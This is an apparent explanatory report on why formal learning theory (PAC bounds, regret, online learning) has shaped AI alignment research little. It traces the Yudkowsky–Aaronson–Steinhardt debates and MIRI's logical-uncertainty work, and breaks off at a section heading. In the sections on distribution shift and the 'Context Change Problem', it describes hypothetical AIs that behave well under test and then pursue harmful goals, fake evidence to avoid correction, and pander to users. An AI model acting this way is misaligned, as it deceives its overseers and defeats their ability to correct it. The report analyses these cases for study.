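# Why formal learning theory has shaped AI alignment research so little

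## Learning theory, alignment research and the gap between them

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a learner can succeed, how fast, and with what resources. The learner is usually an algorithm that learns from data, and a typical theorem gives a number of examples that is enough to reach a stated accuracy. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including in situations absent from training. Alignment researchers have used learning theory very little, even though current AI systems get most of their behaviour by learning from data. This is partly because the two groups formed at different times and publish in different places, and partly because the best-known guarantees of learning theory rest on assumptions that don't hold in many alignment problems.

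### Two communities

Modern learning theory dates from the 1980s. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and looked for classes of concepts that a machine could learn in a reasonable number of steps. E. Mark Gold had already formalised learning using computability theory, and Vladimir Vapnik using statistics. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), Valiant's approach was new because it gave equal weight to the amount of data and the amount of computation, and measured both precisely.

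Researchers soon formed a community around the idea. The Association for Computational Learning has held its Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) every year since 1988. The first proceedings open with several papers on neural networks, according to the listing *1st COLT 1988* in the computer-science bibliography dblp. They include a proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that even a three-node network is computationally hard to train in the worst case. A sister conference, Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), began as a workshop in Tokyo in October 1990, according to the index rankdblp.

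In this report, "formal learning theory" means the statistical and computational theory presented at COLT and ALT, where a result normally gives the number of examples a learner needs or the number of mistakes it can make. Philosophers use the same name for a different tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces that tradition to Hilary Putnam and Gold, with later development by Kevin Kelly and others. It mainly studies whether a method of inquiry eventually settles on the truth, whatever the observations turn out to be, even if the inquirer may never know that it has.

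*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind alignment research to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Organisations came much later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main home of agent foundations (the study of idealised reasoners and agents), dates from 2000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) shows that the field grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and quickly after that, reaching roughly 600 full-time technical staff in 2025. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 estimated that it had no more than 30 people.

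Alignment researchers have never agreed on one definition of their subject. Its target may be a user's instructions, intentions or preferences, or something as broad as human values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, with more than 100 contributors) gives the working definition behind much current research: "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The contributors limit the definition to behaviour because scientists still largely do not know what goals, if any, today's systems have.

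Much of the field's discussion takes place on the AI Alignment Forum. In October 2018, Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical work in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. The site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015 according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The site's maintainers explain in their guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, that they thought a forum with immediate publication was more promising than journals or conferences.

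The 2025 headcount gives a rough measure of the gap between the two groups. Its table of active organisations lists about 12 people under agent foundations or theoretical safety research, about two per cent of the technical total. This figure is uncertain because the compiler guessed staff numbers from team pages and published work, and readers objected that the numbers for the large laboratories were too low. Each organisation also received only one label, so the count misses theorists in groups labelled "evals", and not all of the 12 people it includes would call themselves learning theorists.

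The conferences' lists of topics give a second indication. COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lists topics from kernel methods to quantum learning theory. It does not name alignment or safety, though it excludes neither. ALT's *Call for Papers* for the same year names both. Working for different employers does not explain the separation, since Tor Lattimore, one of COLT's two programme chairs in 2026, works at Google DeepMind, which also has a sizeable safety team.

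### The PAC guarantee

Valiant's framework is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A PAC guarantee is a proof that, with high probability over the training sample, a learner's error on new data from the same source is small. The simplest such theorem takes only a few lines.

Suppose a clean-up program must learn which files on an office computer it may delete. Each file has 63 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is more than a year old, whether a backup exists, and whether anyone has opened it this month. An administrator has marked a sample of files "delete" or "keep". The program looks for a rule that lists conditions, all of which a file must meet to be deleted. For each attribute, a rule can require a "yes", require a "no", or leave the attribute out, so there are 3^63 possible rules, slightly fewer than 2^100.

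The set of rules from which a learner may choose is its hypothesis class, written H. Realizability is the assumption that the true rule, here the one in the administrator's head, belongs to H. Files arrive independently of one another from some fixed source, and the learner need know nothing about that source. Two small numbers complete the set-up. The error ε is the share of new files on which the program may go wrong, and δ is the probability that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the program misses even that target. If the learner picks any rule in H that agrees with all n examples, the guarantee holds whenever

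n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) gives the short proof. A rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of files. A bad rule classifies one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them classifies all n examples correctly is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this bound below δ and solving for n gives the formula.

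For |H| = 2^100 and ε = δ = 0.01, the logarithm of the class size is 69.3 and the logarithm of 1/δ is 4.6. Their sum, divided by 0.01, is about 7,400 examples. This is a small number for a choice among more than 10^30 rules because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples. Greater confidence also requires few additional examples, and cutting δ to one in a million raises the total only to about 8,300. Greater accuracy requires many more because the sum is divided by ε itself, so an error rate of one in a million would take about 74 million examples.

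The formula doesn't account for the computation needed to find a rule that fits the data. This is easy when the rule is a list of conditions. The program starts with every possible condition and removes each one that some file marked "delete" fails to meet. For richer classes of rules, the search can be infeasible even when there is enough data. Servedio recounts that much of learning theory since 1984 has tried to determine which classes can be searched efficiently.

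The theorem's guarantee holds for any source of files, with no need to model it. But the training examples must be independent, and the files the program meets in use must come from the same source as the training files. Servedio illustrates a failure of this second condition with an animal that has learnt which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Someone must also be able to give the right answer for each training example, and the measure of error must capture what people care about. Finally, the theorem requires realizability, although theorists have long studied versions without it.

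A PAC guarantee is one kind of generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. For the deep neural networks behind current AI, the standard bounds have mostly been too loose to be informative.

### Regret, and learning without independent samples

A second branch of learning theory, online learning, drops the independence condition. There is no separate training period. The learner predicts, sees the right answer, and moves on to the next case. Schapire and Dudík (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, let an adversary choose both the cases and the true rule, and then count the learner's mistakes. This is worst-case analysis, which means proving a guarantee that holds whatever the environment does.

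The clean-up program can still limit its mistakes if it keeps every rule that has made no mistake so far and follows the majority of them. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the remaining rules drop out. If the program starts with 2^100 rules and one of them is perfect, it will make at most 100 mistakes, no matter how many cases it sees or in what order.

If no rule is perfect, the learner needs a softer penalty for mistakes. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives each rule, or "expert", a weight of 1, predicts with the weighted majority, and halves the weight of every expert that errs. Each mistake by the learner then removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while the best expert still has a weight of 1/2^m after m mistakes. The total can never fall below that weight, so the learner makes at most 2.41(m + log₂N) mistakes, where N is the number of experts. The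 proof compares the learner with the experts only on the sequence they both face and assumes no probability distribution over the data, so the data need not be independent.

The difference between the two records is the learner's regret, or how much worse it does over time than the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Randomising the method brings the factor of 2.41 down towards 1. Under Schapire and Dudík's bound for the randomised version, a learner with 2^100 experts has an expected regret of at most about 11,800 mistakes over a million rounds, or 1.2 per cent of rounds, and this percentage keeps falling as the number of rounds grows.

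Low regret is relative to the experts, so the learner may still be poor if every expert is poor. The method also needs the right answer after each round. It treats each mistake as an addition to a total, after which the game continues as before.

### A case outside the assumptions

Suppose the administrator's true rule for the clean-up program is to delete files that are more than a year old and have a backup. In the office that supplied the training data, every old file had a backup, so a shorter rule, "delete files more than a year old", gives the right answer on all 7,400 examples. It also gives the right answer on every future file from that office, so the PAC guarantee is correct and the program passes any test drawn from the same source. If the company then installs the program in a second office, where some old files have no backup, it deletes the only copies of those files.

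This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those in which it is used. The theorem still holds, but it covers only the first office. More data from that office would not help, because the two rules always give the same answer there. Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has the same structure. Every green emerald examined before a certain date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green if examined before that date, otherwise blue" equally well.

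The rule the program ends up with depends on the learner. The striking-out procedure would happen to keep the backup condition, since no file marked "delete" ever contradicted it. A learner biased toward short rules would drop it. The PAC guarantee is the same for both. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about large neural networks: infinitely many functions agree with the training data and differ elsewhere, and biases built in by the architecture, the optimiser and the data determine which of them a model learns. The institute's worst case is a model that is indistinguishable from an aligned one throughout training and pursues harmful goals once in use. Both models would have a perfect training record, so that record is no evidence of safety.

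Online learning helps only partly. The program would receive a correction after its first wrong deletion in the second office, and its mistakes would stay within the bound of 100, but the deleted file would still be lost. An action is a trap if its harm cannot be undone, so a learner cannot safely find out about it by trying it. A bound on the number of mistakes gives little protection when a single mistake can do permanent harm. One of UK AISI's open problems is to find an algorithm that controls regret in an environment with traps when the truth may also lie outside the hypothesis class.

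Rare events can cause trouble even without a distribution shift. If one file in 10,000 in the first office were old and had no backup, a sample of 7,400 would miss all such files nearly half the time, and the short rule would still be well within its one per cent error limit.

PAC guarantees assume that someone can mark the right answers, which may not hold for harder tasks. An administrator can judge whether a file should be deleted, but people may be unable to judge long computer programs or advanced scientific arguments unaided. Developers therefore train models against stand-ins such as users' approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to chatbots that learnt in this way to pander to users' opinions. A PAC guarantee for approval would make this worse, because it would ensure that the model learnt to win approval, including by pandering.

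Learning theorists do study this problem. COLT and ALT both list domain adaptation, the study of learners that move from one source of data to another, among their topics. Yet any theorem about such a move needs an assumption that links the old source to the new one. Without one, an adversary can fill the second office with the files on which the two rules disagree. An engineer might find a reasonable assumption for a clean-up program, but it is much harder to say what to assume about a general-purpose AI system that millions of people put to unforeseen uses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes the position that no reliable guarantee can cover such open-ended use. Much of the dispute between the two fields is over whether theorists can find assumptions that are weak enough to be true and strong enough to be useful.

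### What would count as influence

Citations are a poor measure of whether one field has shaped another, because a paper can cite a theorem without relying on it. Three other tests are more demanding.

Learning theory would have influence if alignment researchers worked on problems because theorists had posed them, or in the form theorists had given them. The UK institute is attempting this with an agenda that includes requests for regret bounds and questions about how many examples a system needs to learn a hidden human objective. The agenda will count as influence only if other people take up its questions.

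Learning theory would also influence alignment research if it supplied a method that people use to train, test or monitor AI systems. Boosting, a technique for combining many weak prediction rules into an accurate one, is a clear precedent from the wider field of machine learning. Servedio counts it among learning theory's most influential contributions to applied work. The equivalent for alignment would be a procedure that came out of the theory and that developers run on real models for safety reasons.

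The strictest test is whether a safety argument would fail if a particular theorem were false. Candidate theorems exist for debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a judge. UK AISI cites results under which a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction ε of cases. A developer who relied on such a result would still have to show that training had come close enough to the equilibrium the theorem describes, and say what the system might do in the remaining cases.

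## 2008 to 2014: an early quarrel over worst-case guarantees

The circle that later produced much of alignment research first argued about learning theory on the blog Overcoming Bias and its offshoot LessWrong. Its leading writer, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, taught his readers to treat Bayesian reasoning as the standard for all reasoning under uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Learning theorists often look for guarantees that need no prior. In November 2008, this difference led to a dispute over a single algorithm.

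### The bound and its proof

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008) examines the method for combining experts that appeared above in the discussion of regret. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced it, and Yudkowsky took his proofs from a survey by Avrim Blum. In every round, each of n experts answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph of a forest contains a camouflaged tank.

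The algorithm follows the weighted majority and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. Let M be its mistakes so far and m the best expert's. The total weight starts at n and shrinks by at least a quarter with each of the algorithm's mistakes, but it can't fall below the best expert's own weight:

(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M.

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

M ≤ (m + log₂n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂n).

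With 1,024 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, log₂n is also 10, and the algorithm makes at most 48 mistakes.

A randomised version keeps the same weights but says "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". Let F₁ be the share of the weight behind the wrong answer in round 1, F₂ the share in round 2, and so on. These shares are now also the chances of a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes M is their sum. In round 1 the halving multiplies the total weight by 1 − F₁/2, and likewise in later rounds. The best expert again sets a floor:

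(1/2)^m ≤ n(1 − F₁/2)(1 − F₂/2)(1 − F₃/2)…

After taking natural logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is never less than x, this becomes

M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

For the same 1,024 experts and 10 mistakes, the two terms are 13.9 each, so the bound is about 28, compared with 48 for the deterministic rule. Blum explained that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The deterministic rule does worst when experts with slightly more than half the weight are wrong, because it is then certain to be wrong and only about a quarter of the total weight is removed. In such a round, the randomised rule has nearly an even chance of being right.

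### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had been arguing in a series of posts that randomness cannot make a method better, and he looked for a catch. The coin flips add no information, since the experts' weights change in the same way whatever the algorithm predicts. Guessing in proportion to the weights also resembles a familiar betting error. If 70 per cent of the cards in a pack are blue, always betting on blue wins 70 per cent of the time, but betting on blue at random 70 per cent of the time wins only 58 per cent.

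Yudkowsky attributed the randomised algorithm's advantage to the worst-case analysis. Under the deterministic rule, the experts' total weight falls as slowly as the proof allows only if the wrong answer has barely more than half the weight whenever the rule errs, and no expert is wrong when the rule is right. Only an environment that knew the rule and the current weights could reliably arrange this. The randomised bound holds even if the environment knows both, as long as it doesn't know the coin flips. Yudkowsky suggested recording a string of random bits and giving a copy to the adversary. The algorithm would then make the same predictions as before, but the better bound would no longer hold. He concluded that the improvement came from hiding the random bits from an adversary, and he predicted that the deterministic rule would do better on most real problems, where there is no such adversary.

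One reader simulated experts with independent errors, and the randomised rule did worse on average. Both rules made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allowed. This agrees with Yudkowsky's prediction, although independent errors are a favourable test for it because nobody was choosing cases to hurt the learner.

Yudkowsky also complained that two upper bounds cannot show that one algorithm beats another. This is logically correct, because a better proof might lower the larger bound. As a commenter on the post pointed out, proving a real gap between the algorithms requires a lower bound for deterministic rules.

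A simple example with the 1,024 experts gives such a lower bound. Suppose an adversary knows the learner's deterministic rule and can make every prediction wrong. In each of the first nine rounds, the experts with a clean record split evenly between "yes" and "no", which leaves two with a clean record at the end. Those two then disagree for 21 more rounds. The learner now has 30 mistakes, while the two experts have 21 between them, so one of them has at most 10. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee fewer than 30 mistakes when the best expert makes at most 10, while the randomised rule has an expected total of at most 28. Randomising does help against an adversary who cannot see the coin flips, but the advantage is much smaller than the gap between 28 and 48.

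### Aaronson's replies

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist then at MIT, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He first conceded that randomness never helps if the probability distribution over inputs is fixed. A randomised method is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its score is their average, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture.

The situation changes if a method has to work on every input. Aaronson's clearest example is a string of n bits in which exactly a quarter are 1s, all of them in the left half or all in the right half. The task is to find out which half, and finding a single 1 settles it with certainty. For any deterministic search order, there is a million-bit string in which the first 250,000 bits checked are all 0s, so the search may need 250,001 looks. A search that picks positions at random has a one in four chance of finding a 1 at each look, so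 it needs four looks on average, whatever the string.

Some readers thought this was a trick, because Aaronson compared an average for the randomised search with a worst case for the deterministic one. A very unlucky random search could take as long as the deterministic one, but the chance that it finds no 1 in a thousand looks is below one in 10^120. Another reader traced the confusion to the term "worst case", which Yudkowsky used to mean the worst input together with the worst coin flips, and Aaronson used to mean the worst input with an average taken over the coin flips. Randomness can be very useful under Aaronson's definition but is useless under Yudkowsky's.

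Aaronson agreed that theorists normally treat the environment as a hostile superintelligence, and he called his field "mathematicized paranoia". He explained that they do this because they don't assume they know which inputs will turn up. Yudkowsky replied that once you know your probability distribution, you should use it instead of preparing for the worst. Aaronson called this "an enormous 'once'", since a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what a typical input will be.

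Bad inputs can also be common without any adversary. The simplest form of quicksort, a standard sorting method, is slow on lists that are already in order, which are common in practice. The commenters Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai gave a general reason. A short program usually has a worst input that is easy to describe, namely "the worst input for this program". The kind of prior that Yudkowsky's circle recommended favours simple explanations, so it gives such an input a probability too large to ignore. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that only something like a mind reader would produce the worst case.

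Both men's theorems are correct and compatible. The men disagreed about whether to design algorithms for an assumed distribution of inputs or for every possible input. Nobody had proved whether randomness ever gives more than a modest speed-up on standard yes-or-no problems, a question known as P versus BPP. Most experts expected that it does not, and Yudkowsky said he was making no unusual claim about the question.

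### The power of noise

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning and later an AI safety researcher, returned to the argument in June 2014. *The Power of Noise* (Steinhardt, 2014) sides with Aaronson and calls the quarrel "a debate about Bayesianism in disguise". A Bayesian with a full set of probabilities can always pick the action with the highest expected value, and so never needs to randomize. Steinhardt accepted that reasoning but disputed its premise that one has the probabilities to begin with.

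Some of Steinhardt's examples were games and bargains. A player who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop the losses by choosing at random, and the opponent only has to be a slightly better player, not a superintelligence. In another example, a seller values an object at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 and a coin flip decides who gets the object, each gains $50 on average. Yudkowsky had already granted in 2008 that randomness helps against an opponent who can predict you, so the rock-paper-scissors example added little. Steinhardt noted that the traders could replace the coin flip with an event that both thought had a 50 per cent chance, if they were willing to reveal their beliefs.

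Steinhardt also argued from software design. Programmers build large systems out of components, each guaranteed to produce a certain output for a certain kind of input. A component can check whether a single input is a valid list, but it cannot tell from one input whether its inputs follow a particular distribution. If it relies on their distribution, every component that sends it data must preserve that distribution, and the requirement spreads backwards through the system. A worst-case guarantee avoids this. Readers objected that hardly any real software requires a particular distribution, but Steinhardt took that as support for his argument, because it showed how rarely engineers could rely on such an assumption.

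Steinhardt also used randomised trials as an example. If researchers assign people to a job-training programme by lot, a difference in later earnings is probably due to the programme. Any other method of assignment might be correlated with something else that affects earnings. Commenters replied that matching can balance the groups deterministically on every factor the researchers know about. This is a fair point, but Steinhardt was concerned about factors that nobody had thought to model.

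Yudkowsky answered that, outside cryptography and similar contests, he didn't want his understanding of a program to depend on whether a particular zero came from a random source or a fixed list. The zero has the same effect on the computation either way. That is true of a single run, but a guarantee for every input describes the procedure before the bits are drawn, when it matters whether the input could have been chosen with knowledge of them.

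### Guarantees without a prior

Steinhardt had already written about the larger disagreement in *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (Steinhardt, 2012). Frequentist statisticians judge a procedure by how it would perform whatever the truth is, without assigning prior probabilities to the possible truths. Steinhardt used "frequentist" loosely for everything that isn't Bayesian, including learning theory.

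Steinhardt illustrated the difference with a choice among N boxes. You lose a point if you open the one bad box and gain a point if you open any other, but you don't know which box is bad. You can also decline to choose and score zero. Someone who wants to make the worst outcome as good as possible always declines. A Bayesian who thinks each box is equally likely to be the bad one opens any of them, for an expected gain of (N − 2)/N, or 0.998 points when N is 1,000. Steinhardt recommended the Bayesian approach when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and the frequentist approach when there is no way to get a good prior or when performance must be guaranteed.

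One reader of that essay asked whether anyone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe wouldn't want worst-case guarantees, and so have to reject Bayesian methods. Another reader answered that if the analysis covers every possible world, the worst one is a world in which everybody dies whatever anyone does. All actions then score the same, so the worst case gives no guidance. Steinhardt agreed, and thought that an AI would probably need Bayesian ideas somewhere. A worst-case guarantee is informative only after someone has chosen which worlds to exclude.

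By February 2014 he was less conciliatory. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014) attacked eleven "myths" about the superiority of Bayesian methods. In his view, the most important was the belief that frequentist methods must assume that their model is correct or that the data are independent, and he used online learning as a counterexample.

He imagined betting on horses while knowing nothing about them. Before each race a billion advisers announce their bets, and afterwards you see which horse won. If nobody can win or lose more than a dollar on a race, there is a strategy whose average result comes within ε dollars of the best adviser's after 28/ε² races, or 2,800 races for a margin of ten cents. This holds however the races are related, even if an adversary chooses the winners. The number of races needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of advisers.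 A similar strategy comes within ε of the best computer program up to k bits long after roughly k/ε² observations.

Steinhardt compared the two guarantees. The frequentist promises an error of at most E + ε, assuming that at least one model in a class has an error of at most E. If the data came from the prior, the Bayesian is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method. Steinhardt thought the frequentist assumption was easier to understand and more often true. It can still fail, and matching the best model is worth little if every model in the class predicts badly. The two approaches are closer than his title suggests. When the penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, ordinary Bayesian updating achieves the online bound.

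Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the 2014 essay that Steinhardt had misunderstood what Bayesians were claiming. He saw Bayesianism as a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and thought that if a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He relied partly on Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He argued that a method that allows this must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power.

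Steinhardt was more interested in what limited computers can do. One of his examples was recovering a list of a million numbers, all but 100 of them zero, from 10,000 measurements. He wrote that standard frequentist methods solve this easily, while Bayesian approximations take great effort. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact problem might be intractable. Steinhardt answered that randomly generated measurements almost always make it solvable, and Yudkowsky replied that a fast algorithm was no argument against a theory of knowledge. Each could accept the other's facts because Yudkowsky was defending a standard for ideal reasoners, while Steinhardt was recommending methods for real ones.

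### The Context Change Problem

In the same comment, Yudkowsky raised the point most directly relevant to alignment by asking how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle an AI that maximises smiles. While the AI is weak, its best way to produce smiles is to make people happy, and every test goes well. As it becomes more capable, it realises that its programmers have misread its goal, and it fakes evidence to keep them from correcting it. Finally, it acquires advanced nanotechnology and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky called this the Context Change Problem and said it was his original reason for distrusting frequentist guarantees based on an AI's past behaviour.

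*Context disaster*, his later article on the subject, explains the statistical point with two barrels. Random draws from one barrel can give a guarantee about further draws from it, but none about a different barrel. An AI's behaviour while weak is one barrel and its behaviour once powerful is another. This is a case of distribution shift, with the added difficulty that the AI may know which barrel the testers are drawing from. The article compares such an AI to a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. If you test him on Tuesday by asking for five-dollar bills, he will hand them over just as an honest person would, so the test is almost no evidence of whether he is honest.

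A regret bound doesn't protect against this any better than it protects against other traps, because weighted majority can't distinguish two experts with identical records until they first disagree. Faked evidence also keeps the learner from getting the correct answers it needs.

Steinhardt doubted that the scenario was a useful test, because any answer would involve a lot of hand-waving. He also believed that an agent about as intelligent as a human would cope with changes of context. A reader replied that such changes often trip humans up. Besides, the AI in Yudkowsky's story does cope. It understands its new situation and uses it to pursue the goal it had all along.

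Steinhardt nevertheless sketched a solution. The AI would be an online learner with one extra action, "query programmer", which always carries a small penalty, say 0.001 units of value. When the AI was seriously unsure, asking would carry a smaller expected loss than risking a mistake. As it learned, the penalty would push it towards acting alone. Take the clean-up program from the previous section, and suppose that deleting somebody's only copy of a file loses 100 units. The program should then ask whenever the chance of such a mistake is above one in 100,000. In the second office, its two surviving rules would disagree about an old file with no backup, so it would ask before deleting anything.

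The sketch doesn't explain how the AI would know that chance. Steinhardt acknowledged that he needed an upper limit on the regret from every other action, and he had no method for finding one. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's idea was no more complete. Yudkowsky had proposed a Bayesian AI that learns what its programmers value and asks them when their wishes are ambiguous, perhaps after calculating how much the answer would be worth. The two men had arrived at nearly the same design from opposite theories of statistics. Learning theorists later formalized the idea of asking a human for help.

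Steinhardt then made a deeper argument, in a passage he labelled as mostly rambling. With no assumptions, any action might be disastrous, and even moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe. Assuming that some computer program of less than 10^15 bits determines the consequences of the AI's actions narrows the possibilities, but it hardly helps. For every program that fits the past, a slightly longer one fits it equally well and attaches an enormous penalty to the AI's next action. A Bayesian gives the longer program a low probability and acts anyway. Steinhardt objected that this makes the problem look mostly solved, when the Bayesian has only assumed it away by choosing that prior.

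He was right that a prior doesn't remove the difficulty, but his own design faces it too. A learner that took every such program seriously would query the programmer before every action and never become useful. To act without asking, it must discount some of these programs, and its safety depends on discounting the right ones. Asking for help also works only if the AI is the learner its designers described and reports its doubts honestly, and Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser meets neither condition.

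### What the quarrel settled

The participants settled more of the mathematics than their tone suggests. They agreed that randomness is unnecessary when the distribution is known, and Yudkowsky accepted that it can help against an opponent who can predict everything else. Steinhardt also showed that online learning needs neither independent data nor a correct model. The participants left open how to justify any assumption linking an AI's behaviour under test to its behaviour once it has new powers, a link that neither a prior nor a regret bound supplies.

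Bayesian culture probably did make learning theory less familiar in this circle, since people who believe they already have the correct theory of inference have less reason to study another. *Bayesian Flame*, a LessWrong post, tells its readers that they probably half understand what Bayesians do and have only "a very vague idea" of what frequentists do. Aaronson remarked in 2008 that it felt strange to explain first-year computer science as though it were an embattled ideology. Steinhardt wrote in 2014 that two years earlier he too had been convinced that Bayesian methods were superior, and that losing this conviction had been life-altering.

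But the culture cannot explain most of the later distance. Professional statisticians had the same dispute in the same years without splitting into separate fields. Gelman (2014), a prominent Bayesian, recalled that his colleague Larry Wasserman had written in 2008 that randomised experiments "don't really have a place in Bayesian inference" and had since revised his view. Gelman welcomed the exchange because it let him state his disagreement. In machine learning, Steinhardt had the impression in 2012 that most new graduate students were Bayesians, although readers doubted it and he had no figures, only his experience of groups at Cambridge, MIT and Stanford. The Context Change Problem also doesn't depend on Bayesian views, since any frequentist would agree that a sample from one barrel supports no guarantee about another.

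The two sides also kept talking. In *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*, from October 2013, Aaronson reviewed a talk Yudkowsky had just given at MIT and mentioned that he had been debating LessWrong's ideas for years. Interest in the theory outlasted the argument too. A later commenter on Steinhardt's essay was studying online learning to judge the "AI control" proposals of Paul Christiano, a theorist whose ideas Steinhardt had planned to build on in 2012. Another reader had independently worked out a control scheme much like the "query programmer" sketch.

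## 2013 to 2017: alignment theory outside universities and its expert reviewers

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, started a mathematical research programme while he and Steinhardt were arguing about priors. It had spent its early years, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, writing about the dangers of AI and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main activity, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding how much to give it. MIRI worked outside universities on problems that belonged to no academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy could find few people clearly qualified to judge the results. In 2016 it recruited twelve reviewers to assess them. Their reports are the best record of how academic computer scientists, including specialists in online learning, saw this kind of alignment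 theory.

### Why MIRI chose logic

Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty that comes from missing information, but not with uncertainty that comes from limited computing time. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and a sensible person would say that it has a one in ten chance of being a 7. But the definition of π determines the digit, so a perfect Bayesian, who sees every consequence of what it knows, must give a probability of 0 or 1. Four of the five works that MIRI submitted for review were about logical uncertainty, the problem of finding sensible probabilities for such statements.

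Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the choice of problem in his reply to the reviewers, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for handling exact statements such as "this program outputs 7", not because he expected advanced AI systems to reason by proving theorems. He believed that any general AI would have to act on guesses about computations it had no time to finish, and he doubted that people could make such a system safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning.

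MIRI looked for the obstacles that would remain in designing an aligned AI even with a computer the size of Jupiter, and left efficiency for later. This reversed the priorities of Valiant, who had counted computing steps from the start. MIRI also preferred questions that established fields were unlikely to take up. One reviewer recommended research on the overconfidence of Q-learning, a popular algorithm for training systems by reward. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile, but thought that machine-learning researchers were already well placed to do it. The same reasoning would have given MIRI reason to avoid most of the topics COLT publishes on.

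### Online learning with unlimited delays

MIRI nevertheless ended up with a problem in online learning. A program that predicts the results of long computations gets its corrections late because it must wait for each computation to finish. If the computations keep getting longer, the delays have no upper limit. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) asked whether such a learner can still keep up with the best expert.

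When answers arrive late, a learner can't in general predict nearly as well as the best expert it is compared with. Suppose the cases come in batches of 1, 9, 90, 900 and so on, each nine times as long as all the earlier batches combined. One toss of a fair coin makes every answer in a batch 1 or every answer 0, and the learner sees the answers only when the batch is over. The loss on each forecast is the square of its distance from the right answer. A forecast of ½ has a loss of 0.25, and no learner can expect to do better, because earlier answers give no information about the current toss. After 10,000 cases, any learner has an expected loss of at least 2,500. But if one expert always forecasts 1 and another always forecasts 0, one of them was right throughout the last 9,000 cases and has a total loss of at most 1,000. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least 0.15 per case, and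 the same bound holds at the end of every later batch.

Exponential weighting, the usual algorithm and a general form of the weighted majority method, does even worse than a constant forecast of ½. It puts nearly all its weight on the stubborn expert who did best on the last batch, then follows that expert through a batch nine times as long, with an even chance of being wrong on every case. Its expected loss is about 0.5 per case.

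The paper's positive result relies on the strong assumption that one of the experts is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no forecast based on the same observations has a lower expected loss. In the example, this is the expert who always says ½. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares experts in pairs on cases spaced so far apart that each answer arrives before the next case. With one case per batch, the tosses are independent, and "always ½" gains an average of 0.25 per toss on either stubborn expert. For losses such as squared error, EvOp's forecasts eventually approach the optimal ones, but this may take a very long time, since the first million cases in this example contain only seven tosses. The paper gives only very weak bounds on the time required.

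MIRI's companion paper, *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with logical relationships between statements. For example, a reasoner who knows that two statements can't both be true should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1. Soares thought neither paper was compelling by itself. He found it more interesting that the simplest methods for learning statistical patterns and for respecting logic did not fit together. Attempts to combine the two methods led to MIRI's best-known theorem.

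### Logical induction

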